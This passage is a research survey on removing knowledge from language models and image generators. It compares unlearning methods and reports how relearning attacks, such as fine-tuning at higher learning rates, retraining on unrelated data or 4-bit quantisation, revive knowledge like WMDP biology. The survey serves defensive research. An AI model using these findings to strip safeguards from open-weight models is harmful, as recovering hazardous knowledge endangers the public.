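Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that on-topic text had much less of an advantage in reviving removed knowledge than a benchmark called BLUR had suggested. BLUR's relearning sets differed in size, so one pass through the most relevant set could involve more training steps than one pass through the others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage disappeared. On the Harry Potter task, "lorem ipsum"-style filler text did about as well as passages about Harry.

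They then tested the effects of topic and sentence form separately, using TOFU's invented authors. They used 50 steps of gradient ascent to make the model forget the answers to questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One relearning set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and so contained their names. The other set had questions that asked for full names in the same wording, but about different authors. Training on the set with the names recovered none of the forgotten answers, while training on the set with the shared wording brought the names back within a few updates.

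Yoon and colleagues explain this by dividing each answer into its template ("The full name of the author is") and its keyword, the name. Because the template recurs in many answers, gradient ascent raises the loss on it much more than on the name, so the model mostly forgets how to begin the sentence. Training on similar sentences about anyone restores the template, and the model can then produce the name again.

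To test the explanation, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the forget set before unlearning so that no template would dominate. After 50 steps of unlearning on this version, the names did not return during relearning. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. Its answers on the retain set scored 0.41 for similarity to the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 after unlearning on the original wording. Paraphrasing improved both selectivity and robustness, so at least part of the apparent tradeoff here came from a badly built forget set.

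The finding may not carry over to WMDP, because TOFU's questions are far more repetitive than research papers. Yoon and colleagues measure sentence form by counting the character edits that turn one string into another. By this measure, the lorem ipsum text (0.18) is about as similar to the Harry Potter questions as the passages about Harry are (0.19), so the measure is too crude to reveal much about syntax in natural text. Deeb and Roger's result is also hard to explain by sentence form. They unlearned plain sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions, and the facts came back even though the retraining did not repeat the suppressed phrasing.

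### Forgetting that does not reverse

Some forgetting does survive relearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls forgetting reversible if relearning restores performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruined performance on the retain set. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible and non-catastrophic.

They also measured how far unlearning had moved the model's internal representations. For each layer, they found the two directions along which the original model's activations vary most (the first two principal components) and measured how far the edited model's activations had shifted in the plane those directions define. The mean PCA distance is the average shift over all layers. The table shows the results of applying gradient ascent to Yi-6B for 100 removal requests in a row, then training it on the forget set. The original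 model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate | Forget / retain accuracy after unlearning | Forget / retain accuracy after relearning | Mean PCA distance before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% / 14.4% | 80.8% / 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% / 6.2% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 1.8% | 133.2 |

All three models looked ruined after unlearning, but two of them recovered completely with relearning. The PCA distance distinguished these two from the third before any relearning took place. The strongest evidence that their knowledge had survived is the retain score, which rose from 14.4% to 65.2% after brief training on the forget set. That training can't have taught a model everything in the retain set, so the knowledge must have been there all along.

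Xu and colleagues explain the difference by treating unlearning as a small change *E_i* to the weights *W_i* of each layer. Leaving out the functions between layers, the change in the output of a network with *L* layers is roughly

$$\tilde f(x)-f(x)\approx\sum_i (W_L\cdots E_i\cdots W_1)(x)+\sum_{i<j}(W_L\cdots E_j\cdots E_i\cdots W_1)(x)+\cdots$$

When the changes are small or confined to a few layers, the terms in the expansion that involve a single change dominate. A slight shift near the output can then sharply reduce accuracy while leaving the earlier representations nearly intact. When the changes are large and spread through many layers, the terms that multiply changes together also matter, and the representations drift. This is more an intuition than a proof, because the expansion doesn't describe whether or how later training would reverse the drift.

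The results support the tradeoff thesis because, in the main experiments, Xu and colleagues never saw irreversible forgetting without catastrophic damage to the model. Retraining on as little as 10% of the forget set often restored performance. Edits that left the representations alone were reversible, while edits that changed them deeply enough to last also destroyed the retained knowledge, as one would expect if both kinds of knowledge use the same representations.

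This pattern holds among the methods tested, but it doesn't establish that the damage was necessary. The irreversible model in the table had lost practically everything, so its result doesn't show how much a model would have to lose for moderate robustness. The PCA distance is also too coarse to identify a successful narrow removal. Permanently deleting one protocol would barely change a model's main directions of variation, so by this measure an ideal edit would look much like a reversible one.

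The relearning attack was also probably badly tuned, because it lowered accuracy on the data it trained on. After only six requests at the highest learning rate, gradient ascent with a retain term had left forget accuracy almost unchanged at 77.0%, but relearning on the forget set then lowered it to 61.6%. Some of the forgetting that looked irreversible at that learning rate may therefore have been damage from the attack.

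Xu and colleagues also found a possible exception. They combined gradient ascent and a retain term with WAGLE, a technique that updates only the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and rose to only 31.5% after relearning on unrelated data, while retain accuracy fell from 65.5% to 51.4% and recovered to 53.5%. They call this "seemingly irreversible" and non-catastrophic, but the remaining 12-point loss in retain accuracy is not negligible. The attack was also milder than in the main experiments because it used no forget-set data. Still, the removal was far more selective than any that lasted in the main experiments, and it persisted after relearning on the kind of unrelated text that had reversed RMU.

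## What does it cost to push removal until it resists relearning?

Gradient ascent produced lasting forgetting only by severely damaging the model, but its objective doesn't reward lasting forgetting. Since 2024, researchers have proposed methods that edit a trained model and explicitly aim to make removal durable. If one of these succeeds without harming the model's other abilities, the damage from gradient ascent was a fault of the method. The tradeoff thesis looks stronger if models lose more ability under all of these methods as removal becomes more robust.

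### Rehearsing the attack

The most direct approach is to attack the model repeatedly during training and adjust it until the attacks stop working. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, did this with a method called TAR. It starts from a model that another method has already unlearned. In each round, the developer fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would, then changes the original's weights so that the same attack would recover less. The objective is roughly

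$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[\mathcal{L}_f(A(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\theta_u}(x)\|^2,$$

where *A(θ)* stands for the weights after a simulated attack *A*, *h* for the model's activations, and *θ_u* for the weights TAR started from. The first term is low when the attacked model is still guessing on the forget text, spreading its probability evenly over the possible next tokens. The second keeps the activations close to those of the starting model, to prevent collapse. An exact gradient of the first term would have to run backwards through every step of the simulated attack. TAR uses a cheaper approximation, taking the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the unattacked ones.

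Tamirisa and colleagues claimed in their 2024 preprint that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, but they reduced that number to hundreds in the version published in 2025.

TAR makes models much less capable. The TAR model that Hossain and colleagues tested had lost more than half its MMLU-Pro score before any attack, and Fan and colleagues found that models trained with TAR did much worse than those trained with RMU on tasks where the model has to write out its answers.

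Even then, the protection depends on the attacker's settings. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, ran the same relearning attack at several learning rates on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before and after the attack, with the average number of training steps in brackets. The third row shows a variant of NPO described below.

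| Method | Before | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% (510) | 62.5% (40) | 63.4% (30) |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% (510) | 61.3% (66) | 61.6% (40) |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% (510) | 60.5% (73) | 62.6% (43) |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% (510) | 60.9% (126) | 63.8% (66) |

TAR appears almost impossible to break at the lowest learning rate, but it fails after 126 steps when the attacker raises the rate fivefold. That is about three times as long as RMU lasts, though 126 steps of fine-tuning is still very little work.

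Several other defences also withstood the attacks they were trained to resist but failed when someone changed the learning rate or the data. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, list four published defences, including TAR, and note that none has consistently withstood relearning.

### Flattening the loss

A developer who doesn't want to guess the attacker's settings can prepare for any small change to the weights, whatever training produced it. Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, define a "relearn margin", the smallest change to the weights that brings the unwanted behaviour back. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique borrowed from ordinary training, is meant to widen this margin. Applied to unlearning, it solves

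$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta),$$

where *ℓ_f* is low when the model has forgotten the target and *ℓ_r* is low when it has kept the retain set. The inner maximum picks out the worst point within distance ρ of the current weights, where the model remembers most. The outer minimum makes the model forget even there. In practice, the optimiser takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises *ℓ_f* fastest, works out the gradient at that point, and applies it to the weights it started from. If this works, the unlearned model ends up in a flat region, where small movements in any direction leave the target forgotten.

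The protection covers only weight changes up to size ρ, but an attacker can change the weights by any amount. Fan and a mostly different group of colleagues combined SAM with NPO in an earlier paper (2025). In the table above, adding SAM to NPO delayed relearning by only seven steps at the middle learning rate, which is less than the variation between runs.

Studies disagree about the effect on ability. *Unlearning That Lasts* tested NPO with SAM on little-known historical facts. The resulting model's general answers had a win rate of 0.1 against the original model's, where 0.5 would mean that a judge found them equally good. It still answered 15% of the questions about those facts, and 58% after relearning. The researchers say they could not get the method to work on these facts, so the result may reflect poor tuning. But Yan and colleagues also found that, with long enough training on MUSE's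 book data, the model lost nearly all its knowledge of the retain set, as it did with plain gradient ascent. In Fan and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, SAM made NPO more robust to every kind of fine-tuning they tried.

Yan and colleagues' own method, PRISM, looks for smoothness in the activations as well as the weights. They first train a probe to tell harmful text from harmless text by the activations at one layer. For each activation *z*, they also train the probe on

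$$z^{\text{adv}} = z + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),$$

where *g* is the gradient of the probe's loss at *z*. To a first approximation, this is the small change that confuses the probe most, so the probe learns to cope with such changes. They then freeze the probe and train the model until the probe classes forget-set text as harmless, while SAM flattens the loss in weight space and a further step reduces conflicts between the forget and retain gradients.

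The probe is meant to resist jailbreaks, which tend to shift a harmful prompt's activations towards those of harmless prompts, and SAM is meant to resist relearning. Yan and colleagues report that PRISM withstood several attacks better than earlier methods on WMDP and MUSE, and balanced forgetting and ability better. But satisfying a frozen probe is weak evidence of removal, because the model can do so by changing the few features the probe uses and leaving the facts in place.

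### Moving far from the original weights

SAM is meant to make the neighbourhood of the unlearned model safe. Another option is to move the weights so far from the original model that a short attack can't return them to it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, tested this on small image classifiers, for which training a filtered reference model takes little compute.

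Siddiqui and colleagues built one forget set from unusual pictures of aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. A reference network that had never seen these pictures classified about half of them correctly. Networks that had been trained on the pictures and then made to unlearn them also scored around 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned networks further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for many unlearning methods, while the reference network stayed at 50%. The retain set could not have taught the networks those pictures, because then the reference network would have improved too. When the forget set contained typical pictures, the unlearned networks behaved much like the reference.

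Two properties of the weights predicted which networks would resist relearning. One was the straight-line distance between the unlearned and original weights. The other was linear mode connectivity, meaning that performance stays good all along the straight line between the two. Siddiqui and colleagues then designed methods that push the weights away from the original during unlearning, and these resisted relearning much better than methods that act on a network's outputs or activations. Adding TAR to an already unlearned network gave no extra resistance.

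Moving a network's weights far damages it, and training on the retain set has to repair the damage. In these experiments, the retain set was all the rest of the training data, and unlearning ran for 100 passes. The equivalent for a language model would be something like repeating pretraining many times, and a developer with enough compute for that would do better to train a model on filtered data. The small loss in an image classifier is therefore weak evidence of how much a language model would lose if its weights moved far. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that in a language model it also matters which weights move.

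### Unlearning in layers

Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on some of its forgotten facts also revives others. Qian and colleagues suspect that ordinary unlearning suppresses the whole forget set through a single mechanism, which they call an inhibitor. An attacker who disabled it by retraining on a few facts would then recover all the others. To prevent this, they make the model build several inhibitors.

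They split the forget set at random into parts, say A, B and C. They first unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C, so the model needs an inhibitor specific to A. Next they unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally they unlearn all three. Later retraining the model on C should disable only the last inhibitor, and the earlier ones should continue to suppress A and B.

Layered unlearning worked well in a toy problem, where a simple classifier had to recognise clusters of points on a plane. After ordinary unlearning, relearning the second group of clusters brought accuracy on the first back to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same relearning brought it back to only 30%.

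Qian and colleagues then applied it to Zephyr-7B, splitting the WMDP questions into three parts. The table shows accuracy on one part after the attacker trains the model on text about another. SimNPO is a simplified version of NPO. The original model scored 58% on MMLU.

| Method | MMLU before attack | Train on C, test on A | Train on A, test on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57% | 50% | 49% |
| Layered RMU | 57% | 36% | 54% |
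| SimNPO | 57% | 55% | 54% |
| Layered SimNPO | 55% | 47% | 40% |

Layered RMU did not lower the MMLU score and made A much harder to recover from C, but it was slightly worse than plain RMU at preventing the recovery of C from A. Layered SimNPO gave some protection in both directions but lowered the MMLU score by two points.

The developer chooses the order of the parts but can't control what an attacker trains on. Because the split is random, an attacker who collects virology papers will probably have material close to all three parts, including A, so the layering will do little to hinder them. Qian and colleagues also ran every attack at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. In Rosati and colleagues' test, that was the rate at which TAR resisted the attack and every other method in the table looked stronger than it was. The models and other settings differ between the two studies, so layered unlearning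 might still withstand a higher rate, but the published results don't show whether it would.

Adding more layers is also difficult. The model has to distinguish each part from every other, so the number of distinctions grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, and each stage needs its own tuning. If the account of inhibitors is right, the method only suppresses the knowledge further without removing any of it.

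### A loss that cannot run away

The best published combination of robustness and preserved ability among these methods comes from JensUn, which *Unlearning That Lasts* introduced in 2025. It trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea" and to keep its original output probabilities on the retain set. For both purposes it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions *P* and *Q* with their average *M*:

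$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

This quantity can never exceed log 2, so the optimiser can't keep lowering its loss by making the model's output less and less coherent, as it can with gradient ascent. The ordinary KL divergence to a fixed refusal would also prevent this. The two differ in how training begins.

At first, the model gives the refusal a tiny probability *q*. The size of the forget gradient, measured at the model's raw output scores, is

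$$2(1-q)\ \text{ for KL},\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}\ \text{ for JSD}.$$

With *q* = 0.001, that comes to about 2 for KL and 0.007 for JSD. The retain gradient starts at zero for both, because the model has not yet changed. KL therefore makes a large first change with no retain gradient to oppose it, and in the experiments the model's general answers never recovered. With JSD, the two gradients grow together.

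The main test used 100 questions about five historical subjects, including the Cod Wars (fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland) and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The answers are short names, dates or places, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct knew 76% of them from pretraining. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on all of many rewordings of the question. The relearning attacks ran for 600 steps on either 200 unrelated general-knowledge questions or 400 retain-set questions about similar events. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that each model could answer.

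| Method | Win rate (ideal 0.5) | Before attack | After unrelated questions | After retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain term, 400 steps | 0.15 | 1% | 48% | 53% |
| KL to a refusal, 400 steps | 0.38 | 2% | 43% | 51% |
| RMU, 400 steps | 0.36 | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| JensUn, 200 steps | 0.48 | 0% | 3% | 23% |
| JensUn, 400 steps | 0.53 | 1% | 3% | 3% |

Both JensUn win rates are within sampling error of 0.5, because the judge compared only 300 pairs of answers. Doubling the number of unlearning steps made the removal far more robust without visibly worsening general answers, contrary to the tradeoff thesis.

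Stronger attacks recovered a little more. Training on two of the five subjects brought back only 15% of the others after 1,000 steps, up from 5% after 200. In another test, training on ten of the 20 forgotten questions about the Salem witch trials brought back one of the other ten. Storing the weights at lower precision, a common way to save memory, can also bring back forgotten material. Fan and colleagues found that rounding to 4 bits raised an NPO model's score on forgotten book content from 2.1 to 30.3. The 400-step JensUn model still answered none of the questions at 4 bits.

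For all the relearning tests, the researchers chose favourable subjects, which were less heavily connected to the rest of the training data than very famous ones. Even so, the 200-step model's accuracy on held-out questions about neighbouring events fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, and its MMLU score fell from 59.6% to 57.7%. About 4% of answers on neighbouring subjects also turned into refusals, as did about 9% of answers on those closest to the Cod Wars.

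The damage was much larger for better-connected knowledge. The researchers also used JensUn to remove ten famous people from Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion weights. Afterwards, the model could answer 6% of direct questions about them and complete 16% of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Its accuracy on neighbouring knowledge fell from about 60% to about 42%, a loss of almost a third that its win rate of 0.52 did not reflect. Part of that loss may come from the retain data, which concerned different people from those in the test. But no other method in the comparison removed the target this thoroughly while preserving more of the neighbouring knowledge. Rejection tuning, which trains the model to refuse, preserved the neighbouring knowledge almost completely but left 75% to 89% of the target in place.

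### Related and unrelated fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues' benchmark is the closest thing to a common test, though it doesn't include JensUn or layered unlearning. They applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, targeting WMDP's biology material, then fine-tuned each resulting model for either 100 steps on the forget set or 250 steps on an unrelated task. The unrelated tasks were solving maths word problems, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and deciding whether one sentence implies another. Fine-tuning on the forget set was the harsher test, as one would expect.

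NPO and similar methods generally resisted relearning better when the model was later trained on the forget set, while RMU and similar methods resisted it better when the model was trained on unrelated tasks. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on the larger Qwen2.5-14B with one method from each group.

| Qwen2.5-14B after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, before fine-tuning | 36% | 32% |
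| MMLU | 72% | 76% |
| Maths word problems, written answers | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions | 14% | 45% |
| WMDP, after fine-tuning on the forget set | 69% | 79% |
| WMDP, after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks | 53–70% | 32–36% |

The two models score similarly on multiple-choice tests. The NPO model was ten points more robust to the forget set, but it could no longer write out solutions to maths problems. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a Llama model trained with NPO answers a biology question by repeating a meaningless string of characters.

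Training on maths problems or film reviews restored the NPO model's knowledge of biology, which fits Sondej and Yang's view that crude edits damage general abilities and any ordinary training then repairs the damage. RMU's good result on unrelated tasks is only partly reassuring, because other researchers have reversed RMU's removal by training on general web pages, which cover far more subjects than maths problems do.

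The benchmark also included four methods with added protection. SAM, TAR and a version of NPO trained to keep its forgetting stable across tasks all improved resistance to both kinds of fine-tuning. However, that version of NPO was trained on maths word problems, which were also used in one of the attacks. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations during unlearning, did not consistently help RMU. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its protection being only local, and their plots show a rougher forget loss around the final weights for this method than for TAR.

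The three methods that helped all produced models that gave no correct written answers to the WMDP questions, compared with 70% for the original model and 16% for RMU. A score of zero could mean that the model has forgotten the material very thoroughly, or that it can no longer write a proper answer. TAR's poor results on other written tasks make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

### What the frontier looks like

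These results aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different target knowledge, attacks and measures of ability. But most of them include RMU, and its scores give some idea of how hard each test is. After relearning, RMU scored 14% to 23% on the historical facts, around 50% on the WMDP questions in the layered experiments, and 63% in Rosati and colleagues' test. The historical facts were by far the easiest to keep hidden. JensUn's 3% is impressive next to RMU's 23% in the same test, but it isn't comparable to TAR's 61% on hazardous biology.

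Within single studies, TAR and the NPO family do seem to gain robustness by reducing the model's ability. The reduction is easy to miss because it mostly affects written answers, and most published comparisons rely on multiple-choice scores. Layered RMU barely lowers MMLU scores, but how much robustness it adds depends on which material the attacker has. JensUn gives the clearest sign that a better loss function can improve both selectivity and robustness. Its results also suggest a limit, since the same loss function barely affected knowledge surrounding the Cod Wars but removed a large share of the knowledge surrounding ten celebrities.

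This contrast is roughly what we would expect if removal does more damage when the target is more entangled with other knowledge, though the two experiments also used different models and training data. The virology in WMDP is probably closer to the celebrities than to the Cod Wars, because it shares so much with legitimate biology. The JensUn paper does not test its method on that material. None of these methods has yet removed hazardous knowledge with little damage to written answers while also resisting an attacker who tries more than one learning rate.

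## Must robust removal damage knowledge that shares its representations?

JensUn's uneven results on the celebrities and the Cod Wars can't show whether entanglement caused the damage. Testing this requires changing the amount of entanglement while keeping the data and the unlearning method the same.

### Changing entanglement on purpose

Wybitul and colleagues trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same text from English Wikipedia. Biology articles, about 3.7% of the text, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment represented adjacent knowledge, and everything else was the retain set. The models differed in how much of their training used selective gradient masking, a kind of gradient routing that steers what a model learns from biology articles into a small group of weights. One model never used masking, one used it throughout,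 and the other four used it for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training.

To check that masking separated biology from other subjects, they averaged each passage's final-layer activations into a single vector and compared the vectors across subjects. By all three of their measures, the biology vectors moved away from the others as masking increased, with the largest change between 40% and 60% masking.

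They then unlearned biology from every model with three methods, none of which used information about the masking. The first was RMU, and the second was a version of gradient ascent that concentrates on the tokens a model predicts most confidently. The third, weight divergence, comes from Siddiqui and colleagues and trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their original values. Wybitul and colleagues compared the models when the biology loss had risen by 0.4, which typically meant a drop of about a third in the probability of the correct next token. The table shows how many times larger the damage was in the ordinary model than in the most separated ones.

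| Method | Damage to retain set | Damage to adjacent knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | about 4 times | about 4 times |
| RMU | about 4 times | no clear difference |
| Weight divergence | about 1.3 times, errors overlap | slightly larger, errors overlap |

Since the data and the methods stayed the same, this is the best evidence that entanglement makes unlearning less selective. With gradient ascent, the damage also closely followed the measured separation. The models with up to 40% masking formed one cluster and those with at least 60% formed another. But masking gathers biology knowledge into fewer weights, so localization probably changed along with entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that other properties of the models may have changed too.

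The experiment included no relearning attack, so it can't show how much damage lasting removal would do. The weak result for weight divergence is a reason for caution, because weight divergence is the only one of the three methods designed to resist relearning. It never uses the forget set. It moves the weights, and the model loses biology because nothing in the retain data restores it. If a method disturbs the whole network like this, keeping biology separate probably helps less.

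### Close neighbours lose more

Earlier studies compared different data without changing the model. For *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) assembled three forget sets of 3,000 pictures each, with low, medium and high entanglement, for image classifiers. Their entanglement score is high when the activations for the forget and retain sets are both widely spread around nearly the same centre. Every algorithm they tried did worse at high entanglement than at low. Methods that teach the model wrong labels did especially badly, presumably because teaching a wrong label for one picture also affects how the model labels pictures with similar representations. However, the three forget sets contained different pictures, which could have differed in ways other than entanglement. Zhao and colleagues also found that unlearning is harder when the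 model has memorised the examples.

Similar patterns appear within a single language model. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that the retained examples closest to the forget set in representation space lost the most. In *GONE* (2026), the probability of a correct answer differed by 10% between the retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones (the top quarter) and the least similar quarter. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that unlearning was easier when the algorithm was changed to push the forget and retain representations apart during the process.

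Entanglement can also affect how well the target itself disappears. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) measured how strongly the names in a question are connected by appearing together in the source text, which covered either Harry Potter or American senators. Four language models recalled well-connected facts more often than isolated ones, both before unlearning and after a method that trains the model to give generic answers. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set, the pattern reversed, and the models were least likely to recall the best-connected facts. This reversal suggests that the effect of entanglement depends on the method, although appearing together in text is not the same as sharing weights.

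A simple case shows why closeness should matter at all. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) analyses linear regression, where a model predicts a number by multiplying each input feature by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose that the model's error on a forgotten example *x_f* is *r*, and that we take one step of gradient ascent with step size η. The prediction for some other example *x_q* then changes by

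$$\eta\, r\,(x_f\cdot x_q).$$

The dot product is zero when the two examples share no features, and it grows as they become more alike. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* counts a loss as collateral only if retraining without the forgotten examples would have avoided it.

### When one step must do damage

In a neural network, the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss play a similar role. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, worked out when a small step that raises the forget loss by at least *Q* must also raise the retain loss. The step can move the weights by at most *R*.

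Let *g_f* be the gradient of the forget loss. The most that a step of length *R* can raise that loss is *R*‖*g_f*‖, so *q* = *Q*/(*R*‖*g_f*‖) is the demanded share of the fastest possible forgetting. If φ is the angle between the forget and retain gradients, their condition simplifies, and damage is unavoidable exactly when

$$\varphi < \arcsin q.$$

A developer who wants forgetting to proceed at half the fastest possible rate must accept damage if the angle between the gradients is under 30°. At 90% of the fastest rate, damage is unavoidable below about 64°. At a very slow rate, it is unavoidable only if the gradients point in almost the same direction. So overlap alone doesn't force damage at every step, and accepting slower forgetting gives a developer more room to avoid it.

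This is a limited argument against the strong form of the tradeoff thesis. The calculation treats the loss as linear, which is accurate only for small steps, and Chen and colleagues note that the same forget data can become harder to unlearn after several steps. It also considers only the average retain loss, which can hold steady while the model gets worse on one retained fact and better on another. Most importantly, a rise in the forget loss does not establish lasting removal, because the steps that spare the retain set may produce the narrow suppression that fine-tuning reverses.

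### A lower bound for image generators

Wang and colleagues try to prove that damage is unavoidable however the developer edits the model. Their main test case is Stable Diffusion v1.4, which starts from random noise and turns it into a picture over 50 steps, guided by a text prompt. For each prompt *p*, they take the activations at one layer and one step and average them into a vector Φ_θ(*p*), where θ again stands for the model's weights. The region of a concept such as "horse" is the set of vectors from all prompts that produce a picture of a horse. They widen each region to include every point within a distance ρ of it, and define the overlap coefficient as

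$$\kappa = \frac{\text{volume of the horse region shared with other concepts}}{\text{volume of the horse region}}.$$

The erasure is ε-robust if no prompt makes the edited model produce a horse with probability above ε. The damage γ is the average distance the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts.

The theorem assumes smoothness and minimum displacement. Smoothness means that the probability of drawing a given concept can differ between two activation vectors by at most *L* times the distance between them, whether the vectors come from two prompts or from the same prompt before and after the edit. Minimum displacement means that an edit that robustly erases horses must move every activation in the horse region by at least some distance Δ. The proof has three steps.

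1. A prompt that used to produce a horse now does so with probability at most ε, so the probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε. By smoothness, the edit must have moved that prompt's activation by at least (1 − ε)/*L*.
2. A share κ of the horse region also belongs to other concepts. If a donkey prompt has its activation there, the edit moves that activation at least as far.
3. If at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap, the average displacement over all of them is at least κ times that distance.

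The result is

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

If the overlap κ is above zero, no method can achieve both perfect erasure (ε = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0). For a fixed level of erasure, the minimum damage grows in proportion to κ.

### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues couldn't compute volumes in a space with so many dimensions, so they estimated κ from samples. They generated 50 activation vectors for each concept and counted how many of the target's vectors lay close to one from a neighbouring concept. Two vectors counted as close if they were no further apart than the typical distance between two of the target's own vectors. The estimates were 0.27 for castle, 0.77 for cat, 0.81 for horse, 0.82 for bear and 0.89 for dog.

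They then erased these five concepts with thirteen methods. An automatic classifier judged whether the target still appeared when a prompt named it and when a prompt only hinted at it, as "a jockey at the racetrack" hints at a horse. It also checked how well the model could still draw the neighbours, compared with the original model. The table gives averages for six of the methods.

| Method | Target erased when named | Target drawn from hints | Neighbours preserved |
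|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| RECE | 99.4% | 3.0% | 56.1% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

No method averaged above 90% on erasure and above 80% on preservation. TRUST came closest, with 94.2% on erasure and 76.4% on preservation. STEREO, which searches for artificial words that bring the target back and then suppresses everything those words have in common, erased more named targets than any other method but also destroyed the most neighbours.

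STEREO's losses, however, are weak evidence that robust removal must do this much damage. RECE erased almost as many targets when prompts named them, produced them slightly less often when prompts only hinted at them, and preserved three times as much. SLD did better still, but it only steers the image during generation, so anyone with the weights could switch it off. For cat, AdvUnlearn beat STEREO on every measure. It erased the target completely and preserved 72.4% of the neighbours, while STEREO achieved 93% erasure and preserved 27.6%.

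Some targets were much easier than others. Wang and colleagues later added five more targets and tested four of the methods on them. They report only three results that passed both thresholds across all ten targets. SEOT and AdvUnlearn passed on castle, and a method called ESD passed on snake, the target with the second-lowest overlap at 0.37. ESD's success on snake is doubtful, because hints produced a snake more often after erasure (6.8%) than before (6.0%). AdvUnlearn's result on castle is much stronger, because it erased every named castle, reduced the rate for hints from 9.5% to 1.0%, and preserved 83.1% of the neighbours.

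The damage also tended to increase with overlap. STEREO preserved 32% of the neighbours for castle, 28% for cat, 15% for horse, 14% for bear and 2% for dog. The trend was much flatter for the five added targets. The estimated overlap was 0.37 for snake and 0.83 for car, but average preservation over the four methods was only slightly lower for car, at 58.8% compared with 65.0% for snake.

### A constant fitted to the same data

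Wang and colleagues tested the formula by measuring how far several methods moved the activations for neighbouring concepts. With *L* = 0.0035 and complete erasure, the formula gives a minimum displacement of about 77 for castle (0.27/0.0035) and 254 for dog (0.89/0.0035). STEREO's measured displacements were 75.9 and 257.0.

Wang and colleagues obtained *L* by fitting the formula to these same points. For the five original targets, the fitted values ranged only from 0.0032 to 0.0035. The close match therefore tests only whether displacement is proportional to overlap and does not support the predicted size of the minimum.

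Even the proportionality depends on the choice of layer. The overlaps come from a layer in the middle of the network and the displacements from a later one. Wang and colleagues also estimated overlap at the later layer, where it was 0.39 for castle, 0.36 for cat and 0.76 for dog. With those figures, the same formula gives values of *L* that vary more than threefold, from about 0.0015 to 0.0050. They justify combining measurements from different layers on the grounds that the two layers rank the concepts similarly, but a similar ranking is weaker evidence than a constant ratio.

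Other results in the same data conflict with the fitted constant. At *L* = 0.0035, erasing "cat" completely should move its neighbours by at least about 220, but AdvUnlearn erased it with a displacement of 110.5. If the theorem is correct, *L* must be at least twice as large, which means STEREO moved cat's neighbours at least twice as far as necessary.

Wang and colleagues estimated *L* independently by comparing pairs of prompts in the original model, and got about 0.174. Using that value would lower the minimum for dog from 254 to about 5. They suggest that the fitted value describes behaviour close to the target, while the larger value covers a wider range of prompts. The two estimates also came from different layers and different ways of averaging the activations, so they aren't directly comparable and the size of the bound remains untested.

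### Does the proof assume its conclusion?

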